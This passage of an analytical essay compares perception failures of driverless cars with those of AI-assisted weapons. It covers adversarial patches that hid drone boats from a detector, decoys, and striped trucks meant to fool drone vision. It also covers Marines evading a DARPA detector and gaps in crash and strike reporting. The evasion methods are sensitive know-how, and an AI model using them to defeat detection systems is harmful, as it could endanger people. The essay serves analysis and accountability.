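*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge about the detector they were trying to fool. The task was to detect drone boats, uncrewed craft that can carry explosives, in images from a camera on shore. Adding a digital patch to the hull hid 18% to 29% of the boats when the attacker knew the detector or had a similar one, but only 5% to 8% when the detector had a different design. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 images, so small differences mean little, but the drop is consistent with the idea that secrecy gives a detector some protection.

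None of Reifschneider's 420 attempts made the detector label a hostile boat as a harmless one. An attacker could get that result more simply by using a real fishing boat, as Houthi forces have done in the Red Sea. For now, ordinary disguise seems a greater threat to military detectors than specially computed patterns.

### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

During NATO's 78-day air campaign in 1999, Serbian forces in Kosovo misled pilots with simple decoys. The British newspaper The Independent described fake tanks made of black logs on old lorry wheels. The Serbs also protected a bridge by building a decoy out of plastic sheeting 300 metres away, and NATO "destroyed" the decoy many times.

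The number of real tanks that NATO destroyed is still disputed. American military leaders first claimed that it destroyed about half of the 300 in Kosovo. NATO finally assessed that it had hit 93 and destroyed 26 of those, while the Serbian commander admitted to losing 13. Haun (2019), who flew A-10 attack aircraft in the campaign, gives these figures in *Attacking Fielded Forces* and partly defends the pilots, saying that they often bombed possible decoys deliberately because they had plenty of bombs and few real targets. The Serbs also towed damaged vehicles away, which made some genuine hits look like false claims.

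Ukraine has used similar methods against Russia. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian servicemen are using HIMARS mockups as decoys* relays a Washington Post report that wooden copies of an American rocket launcher drew at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes fake Patriot batteries made of painted wood and scrap, with soldiers moving around them to make them look active. Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five real Patriot systems by May 2025, and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by that October and was still using them.

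Some newer tricks seem to target software. In 2023 Russia began placing tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said this made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft on its airfields. Justin Bronk, an airpower expert quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*, thinks the outlines were probably meant to attract drones with simple image recognition.

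In 2026 Russian trucks appeared with bold black-and-white stripes while Ukraine was attacking supply routes with AI-assisted drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that the stripes make a truck look unlike the images in a detector's training data. A person would easily recognize a striped truck. The stripes could work even if Russia knew only that the detector's developers had probably not trained it on striped trucks.

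There are no public figures for how well the stripes work. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, said Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage but declined to give details. The drones may depend on human pilots for much of their target selection, which would limit the benefit of fooling the software.

The clearest account of people outwitting a learned detector is in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent six days training a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, DARPA challenged eight Marines to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked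 behind a small fir tree.

The Marines did not need to study the software's code because they knew its examples showed people walking, so they moved in other ways. A human guard would have noticed giggling from a box, so the result is good evidence that learned detectors can have weaknesses people do not share. It is not a good guide to current error rates, because the system had only six days of examples and Scharre said in 2023 that the result did not reflect the AI of that time.

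### Training data for roads and for war

Car companies can collect new training data by driving. Waymo's taxis often drive the same streets, and engineers can send a car back to a place where the software failed. Streets change, but road users do not change their appearance in response to software updates.

Military datasets are often tiny by comparison. Stein and colleagues had 24 training photographs of each vehicle type. Only 261 of the more than 25,000 vessel images Reifschneider assembled showed drone boats. Radar images are also expensive to collect, and armed forces keep many of them secret, as Lemeire and colleagues point out. Yet radar models need thousands of labelled examples, because a target's appearance changes with the viewing angle. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) adds that military targets have moving parts and can carry extra equipment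 such as fuel tanks. Simulated images can fill some gaps, but their differences from real ones create another distribution shift.

Old data also becomes less useful as an enemy adapts. Haun writes that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days in Kosovo. Humphreys expects a similar cycle with the striped trucks. Ukraine would need thousands of images of them to retrain its detectors, and Russia could then change the pattern.

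The work at TNO suggests that retraining may be quicker than that. Stein and colleagues used image-editing software to add camouflage to their existing photographs, producing 1,080 artificial images. Adding these to the training data raised the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 without lowering its score on uncamouflaged ones. That recovered less than half of the loss, but it needed no photographs of the real camouflage. The method works best when developers can describe the disguise in advance. It was less successful with multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military material that the software could not imitate well without extra examples.

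### Road failure rates as a lower bound

If learned perception fails on streets where nobody is trying to fool it, one might conclude that it must fail at least as often in war. On this view, the failure rate of a driving system is a lower bound for that of a weapon. The reasoning is intuitive, but it skips a step. Let d be the share of a weapon's encounters that involve deception. Its overall error rate is then

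(1 − d) × error rate without deception + d × error rate with deception

Deception raises a weapon's overall error rate above what it would be in the same war without deception, but not necessarily above the error rate on a road. Suppose a detector looking for warships on open water errs in 1% of ordinary encounters and 20% of deceptive ones, and one encounter in ten is deceptive. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. A detector looking for pedestrians on a crowded street could easily have a higher error rate even if nobody is trying to fool it.

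The lower bound holds only if the weapon's task is at least as hard as the car's, and the warship detector's task is easier. Other weapons may have to judge whether the people in a vehicle are fighters, as at Barisha, and a driving error rate does not measure how well they can do that.

The models must be comparable too. Uber's 2018 software is too old to set a minimum error rate for a new weapon. Waymo's software is current, but its taxis carry several kinds of sensor, whereas the American-made Hornet drones that Ukraine uses reportedly cost $6,000 each. Waymo's taxis also crash so rarely that a minimum error rate based on them would rule out very little.

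Finally, the weapon must have no advantage that offsets the enemy's efforts. Radar could be one, since a boat that a patch hides from a camera still appears on radar, and the mismatch can raise an alarm. Better cameras are another. Haun had only binoculars in Kosovo, but by 2004 Haun could often tell a man from a woman by their walk using the A-10's targeting pod. Such advantages can be lost in war. In Ukraine, jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, according to the Modern War Institute, so even a rough decoy can pass as real.

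Road failure rates are therefore not a reliable lower bound on failure rates in war. But if a type of error occurs on roads without anyone trying to cause it, an enemy may be able to cause it on purpose. Uber's software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg, though nobody was trying to confuse it, and soldiers could try to produce the same instability with a tarpaulin.

More errors also don't always mean more wrongful deaths. Camouflage mostly causes misses, and a weapon that fails to detect a truck doesn't attack it. A decoy causes a false alarm, but the missile usually destroys wood or plastic. The wrongful strike that Haun describes in most detail did not involve deception. Haun saw tank tracks leading to a barn near the village of Viti and directed an attack on it. The tracks were real, but the Serbian tanks had left the day before, and the farmer had moved 60 sheep into the barn.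 The farmer and his wife were in the attached house and escaped. The cause was out-of-date information, as it apparently was at Minab, though one strike cannot show what usually goes wrong.

### Human crews and written rules

The objection about deception gives little reason to prefer the older air-defence accidents to the Uber and Tesla crashes as evidence, because nobody was trying to deceive the sensors in either group. The airliner near the Vincennes was transmitting its correct code, the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and the F/A-18 was returning to its carrier.

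The Vincennes accident provides evidence about the fear of deception, since Admiral Crowe thought an attacker might imitate an airliner. Drivers have no such reason to distrust a pedestrian's appearance. The Vincennes is therefore a better precedent than road accidents on this point, although it concerns how people reason rather than how software behaves.

Deception also works against systems that use no machine learning. The decoys in Kosovo fooled pilots, and Ukraine's fake Patriots have fooled Russian analysts. ABC News' *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys* describes a Russian plan to surround a few explosive drones with swarms of cheap foam ones, so that Ukraine would use up expensive air-defence missiles. An enemy who knew Patriot's written criteria for a hostile missile could design a decoy to meet them.

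Learned detectors can also be fooled by stripes on a truck or a patch on a roof that look odd to people, whereas a decoy such as a wooden launcher has to convince a person. Unlike the air-defence accidents and the decoys of 1999, the experiments on road signs and car detectors provide evidence about this weakness, so civilian research is still more informative than the older military cases, even on deception.

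Human reviewers could catch some of these errors if they look at the image itself, but not if they rely on the software to point out objects. A reviewer who sees a list of detected trucks has no reason to look for a striped one the software missed.

### Civilians who look like targets

An enemy could also try to make a protected object look like a target. The Asser Institute's *Is wearing sunglasses an attack?* (2024) describes a 3D-printed turtle from 2017 that looked ordinary to people but had a surface pattern that led an image classifier to label it a rifle. A similar pattern on a civilian vehicle could attract an attack, and the enemy might benefit from the wasted weapon and the public outrage.

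It is unclear how practical this would be. Reifschneider failed to get hostile boats classified as harmless, but cites an earlier experiment in which a patch made a detector label a car as a bus in more than 90% of attempts, including physical ones. Neither experiment tried to make a civilian object look military. An enemy might not need a special pattern, since a wooden rocket launcher beside a block of flats could draw a missile that kills the residents.

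Legal responsibility is also uncertain. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik asks whether the side using the weapon or the side deceiving it should bear the duties that the laws of war place on an attacker, and proposes a model based on foreseeable harm. In August 2026, the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* welcomed a new research project, led by Kwik, on how the law governs defences against enemy AI.

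Enemies can endanger civilians without altering civilian property. When fighters use fishing boats, for example, every fishing boat becomes more suspicious. Reifschneider tested a defence that compares a boat's apparent type with its movement and flags mismatches, such as a pleasure boat heading unusually fast towards a protected site. No recordings of real attacks were public, so the test combined real tracks of harmless boats with simulated attacks.

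In some attacks, a boat disguised as a pleasure craft turned straight towards the site from within four nautical miles, at 15 to 20 knots. Checking how fast the boat was closing in on the site caught 94% to 95% of these attacks, while checking speed alone caught about 12%. With both checks, the system also flagged 4.9% of all harmless approaches and 12.3% of those by real pleasure boats. If 200 pleasure boats approached a port over a weekend, about 25 would be flagged. That many false alarms would be tolerable if a patrol boat went to look, but not if a weapon fired automatically.

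Retraining a detector to recognise disguised vehicles carries a similar risk. If Ukraine's developers train a model to ignore paint, it has to rely more on shape, and military and civilian trucks can have the same shape. The roads where Ukraine's drones hunt for Russian trucks also carry civilian traffic. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not start detecting school buses.

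## Why civilian failures are better documented, and how that biases the evidence

The second-by-second record of the Tempe crash exists because an agency independent of Uber investigated it and published its findings. No such agency investigates military strikes. That makes road accidents attractive as evidence, but it also means the published failures of cars and weapons are not a representative sample of all their failures.

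### How a road crash becomes public

The NTSB does not regulate or operate any form of transport, so it has no rules or services of its own to defend. An NTSB presentation from 2012 describes a board of five members with fixed, staggered terms and a balance between the political parties. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. These protections did not prevent President Trump from dismissing one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

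The NTSB has only about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents a year, so it depends on outside help. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency invites organisations with useful technical knowledge to join an investigation as "parties", but does not let them send lawyers. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties in the Tempe case. The parties check the factual reports, which then go into a public file called the docket. They take no part in the analysis, but they can add proposed findings to the docket. The board debates its final report at a public meeting.

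Federal law also bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from cooperating.

NHTSA collects reports on far more road crashes, but in much less detail. Since 2021 it has required certain companies to report crashes in which driver assistance or a driverless system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Penalties can reach about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the rules from 16 June 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the order dropped a one-day deadline for reports.

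| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a serious crash | One day | Five days |
| Driver-assistance crash in which the only trigger is that a vehicle needed towing | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Minor crash of a driverless car | Reportable after any property damage | Reportable if damage exceeds $1,000, or in certain other cases |
| Crash involving several companies | Each company reports | Usually one company reports |

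The changes reduce paperwork but make comparisons of crash counts from before and after June 2025 unreliable. For example, the number of reported driver-assistance crashes could fall simply because some tow-aways no longer have to be reported.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles started collecting reports in 2014, seven years before NHTSA did. It required companies testing self-driving cars to report any collision within ten days and to submit a yearly count of disengagements, which are times when the software or the test driver ended autonomous driving. The disengagement counts are a rare record of failures that did not end in a crash, although companies differed in what they counted.

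Lawsuits are another source, because a court can make a company hand over internal documents and have its engineers testify. A settlement usually stops this before trial, as when Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family.

### Why military failures stay out of sight

When a military strike goes wrong, the armed force responsible usually runs the inquiry, classifies the evidence and decides what to publish. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy that learns which trucks a detector misses can disguise its own trucks to match. But secrecy also spares officers and governments embarrassment, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason applies.

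States also review new weapons before using them, but seldom in public. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to determine whether a new weapon would violate international law, but doesn't require them to publish the result. The United States has not joined the treaty and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Court cases rarely supply the missing evidence about military failures. In 1992 a US appeals court rejected a suit by relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 against the government and the makers of the Aegis combat system, because American law bars claims over combat activities in wartime.

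The military never released its second review of the 2019 attack at Barisha in Syria, and the public learned of Maven's part only in 2026, as Shabibi notes. For more than six years, nobody outside the military could have counted the attack as a case involving machine learning.

The strike on the school in Minab is much better known, but the public has learned about it mostly from people outside the Pentagon. Four months after the strike, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press investigation, relied on videos, satellite images, human-rights reports and interviews. Iran had also shut down the internet and kept out most foreign journalists.

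Pentagon investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July more than two dozen senators demanded the findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing". But in October Crust News relayed a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been almost finished for months.

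The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. The need to protect secrets is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for its longer delay over Minab.

### Vincennes and Patriot as exceptions

The Vincennes and Tornado shootdowns are unusually well documented, and in both cases a foreign government wanted answers. Iran complained to the UN Security Council about the airliner, and a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, held its own investigation. The Pentagon released a censored version of the Fogarty report within seven weeks of the shootdown. The Tornado's crew were British, so the RAF held an inquiry and a minister reported its findings to Parliament.

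The second Patriot shootdown is a rough test of whether pressure from allies leads to better public records. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, another Patriot killed an American pilot, and no foreign government had a stake in the case. The public received a summary of US Central Command's inquiry, and accounts still conflict over whether anyone decided to fire. This fits the explanation, but it is only one comparison. The battalion's data recorders were also reportedly not working, so there may have been less to publish.

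Pressure from abroad doesn't always lead to disclosure. Iranian officials call the Minab strike a war crime, but the Pentagon has not published its findings, and in June 2026 President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." In 1988, by contrast, the United States acknowledged on the day of the Iran Air Flight 655 shootdown that its ship had fired.

Armed forces sometimes publish reports without a foreign government asking, as the US Navy did in 2025 after the Gettysburg shot down one of the Navy's own jets. But that case, like both Patriot shootdowns, involved military aircrew on the same side as the people who fired. The three men in the vehicle at Barisha had no government or armed force to demand an inquiry for them. Someone who read only the official reports could easily conclude that misidentification is mainly a danger to friendly aircraft.

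### A count that depends on disclosure

A detailed report makes a case easy to cite, whether or not the case is typical. Suppose a fleet of cars has 1,000 perception failures in a year. In 100 of them, the car misses a person or vehicle and someone is hurt. In the other 900, it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and nobody is hurt. Injuries attract police and regulators, so most of the 100 become public and very few of the 900 do.

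| Failure | Actual number | Share published | Published reports | Share of all published reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss that injures someone | 100 | 90% | 90 | 83% |
| Needless braking without injury | 900 | 2% | 18 | 17% |

Misses are 10% of the failures but 83% of the reports. In general,

published odds = true odds × (share of first type published ÷ share of second type published)

Here the true odds of a miss are 1 to 9, but a miss is 45 times as likely to be published as needless braking, so the published odds are 5 to 1. An analyst who knew what share of each kind of failure is published could work back to the true odds. But if the share for needless braking is known only to be between 1% and 10%, the 18 reports could represent 180 to 1,800 events, and misses could make up between 5% and 36% of all failures.

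The same problem affects comparisons between cars and weapons. If 90% of car failures become public but only 5% of weapon failures do, 100 failures of each kind will produce 90 car cases and five weapon cases, even though the two fail equally often.

Failures that leave detailed logs are the easiest to study. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could publish the changing labels that Uber's software had logged, whereas the log from the Williston crash held no labels for the undetected truck. The fame of the Tempe crash may therefore make changing labels seem more important than complete failures to detect an object.

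Cars also differ in how much data they send to their manufacturers. NHTSA's page for its published crash data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a company whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes because it learns of more. Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of driver-assistance crash reports, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how far their cars travel, so the data cannot show how much of Tesla's share comes from heavier use or better crash detection.

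NHTSA's order is also limited to publicly accessible roads, so it leaves out failures on test tracks and in simulations, where engineers deliberately look for weaknesses. Driverless taxis have mostly operated in a few American cities with mild winters, and Uber did not test in heavy rain or snow. The record of driverless cars therefore includes little about bad weather, which armies cannot always avoid.

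Deaths also receive more attention than near misses. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States but only "selected highway accidents" (NTSB, *What is the National Transportation Safety Board?*). It chooses a handful of road crashes a year for their broader lessons (Insurance Journal, *Report Offers Details But No Finding of Cause of Tesla Crash*, 2017). The NTSB learned what had happened at Williston only when NHTSA opened an investigation, seven weeks after the crash.

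Former Tesla employees who labelled driving videos have described cars nearly hitting children. NHTSA's order does not require companies to report near misses, as two senators complained in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Yet a near miss can involve the same perception error as a fatal crash, and whether someone dies may depend on how quickly a child steps back.

### What companies withhold

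Civilian investigators often depend on the company they are investigating. At Williston, the NTSB needed Tesla's own software to extract and read the car's data because no commercial tool could. Fortune (2018) contrasts this with aircraft flight recorders, which store data in an accessible format. Uber supplied the data on the Tempe crash and a playback of what the sensors had recorded. A company that falsified such data would risk exposure in court, but investigators may not know which recordings to ask for.

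The NTSB can punish a party by removing it from an investigation, but it may still need that party's help. In April 2018, the NTSB told Tesla that it was no longer a party to the Mountain View investigation because the company had released incomplete information and speculated about the cause (NTSB, 2018). Tesla remained involved in two other investigations, and the final Mountain View report still drew on what Tesla's engineers suspected.

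Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Electrek found that Tesla had withheld the description in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter about data on eight incidents, Tesla argues that disclosure would reveal how its software works and cause "substantial competitive harm".

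By October 2026 Electrek had matched nine of Tesla's redacted reports to fatal crashes that local news had covered as ordinary accidents. It compared the time, city, vehicle and outcome, and checked that no other crash that month fitted. The matches show that the federal data and the news coverage were both incomplete, but not that the software caused the deaths. In two of the nine, another vehicle ran into a Tesla that had stopped on a motorway. Autopilot can stop a car in its lane when the driver no longer responds to warnings, so the software may have been working as designed.

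More openness can also show that the software was not at fault. Until 2026, Tesla was the only company that withheld every description of its driverless crashes. It then released descriptions of all 17. Most of the crashes were not the software's fault, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a person was driving the car remotely in at least two. Without the descriptions, an analyst could have counted both as failures of automated driving. However, Tesla chose what to release, so its thousands of redacted driver-assistance reports may be less favourable.

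Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of its 2023 crash in San Francisco. Its first report to NHTSA left out that the taxi had dragged a woman. According to a law firm's report that Cruise later published, employees showed officials a video and relied on it to show what had happened, but connection problems interrupted some of the showings. California's regulator said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video.

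California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, then admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. Several agencies had the power to question Cruise, so the omission was hard to keep up. An armed force investigating its own strike faces much less outside scrutiny.

### Proposals for military incident reporting

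Arnold and Toner's 2021 paper on AI accidents recommends that the US government help organisations share information about accidents and near misses. The senators who wrote about Minab wanted the Pentagon to publish an unclassified version of its findings and a plan of specific corrective actions. A permanent system could go further and require armed forces to keep the software's labels and confidence scores after a suspected error, and to give them to an investigator outside the chain of command.

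The main objection is that such reports would help an enemy. Removing the code and technical details would not fully solve this, because an enemy could act on a plain statement that a detector misses striped trucks. This is a good reason not to publish the current weaknesses of a weapon in use, but a much weaker reason to keep them from outside investigators with security clearances, or to keep a report secret after developers have replaced the model.

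Crews may also be less honest if their statements could end their careers. The US Air Force therefore holds two inquiries after a serious aircraft accident, a confidential one to prevent a repeat and a separate one that it can publish. The ban on using NTSB reports in damages suits serves a similar purpose. Armed forces could use the same approach for targeting errors.

A harder problem is that a weapon's operator may never learn that the weapon made a mistake. A driverless car that hits someone leaves a victim, witnesses and usually a police report, but a drone's log might record "military truck, 94%" without anyone ever checking what the vehicle was. A reporting system would therefore need evidence from the ground, such as Airwars' work to identify the dead at Minab.

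A military reporting system would also need to count how many objects the software examined, including those it correctly left alone. NHTSA's system lacks comparable figures, and the two senators have asked the agency to collect mileage, the number of vehicles in use and incidents that don't end in a crash. According to the senators, NHTSA regards its order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. A military system without such figures could reveal a new kind of failure, but not how often it happens.

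### What silence can show

A lack of reports is evidence that a failure did not happen only if people would probably have heard about it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a weapon's classifier has caused a wrongful attack, then finds no public report of one. If such an attack would have had a 90% chance of becoming public, the probability that it happened falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = about 9%

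If it had only a 5% chance of becoming public, the same calculation gives about 49%, so this person has learned almost nothing from the silence.

If a driverless taxi kills a pedestrian in an American city, the company has five days to tell NHTSA, and the police and local reporters will probably know sooner. Military targeting failures are less likely to be documented. The absence of a documented strike in which a learned classifier mislabelled civilians is therefore very weak evidence that such classifiers are reliable.

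Secrecy is also poor evidence that the software failed. The Pentagon might withhold the Minab findings because they implicate Maven or senior officers, or because any account of the children's deaths would be politically damaging. Palantir may be right that there is no evidence its software caused the strike, but outsiders cannot check that without the Pentagon's records.
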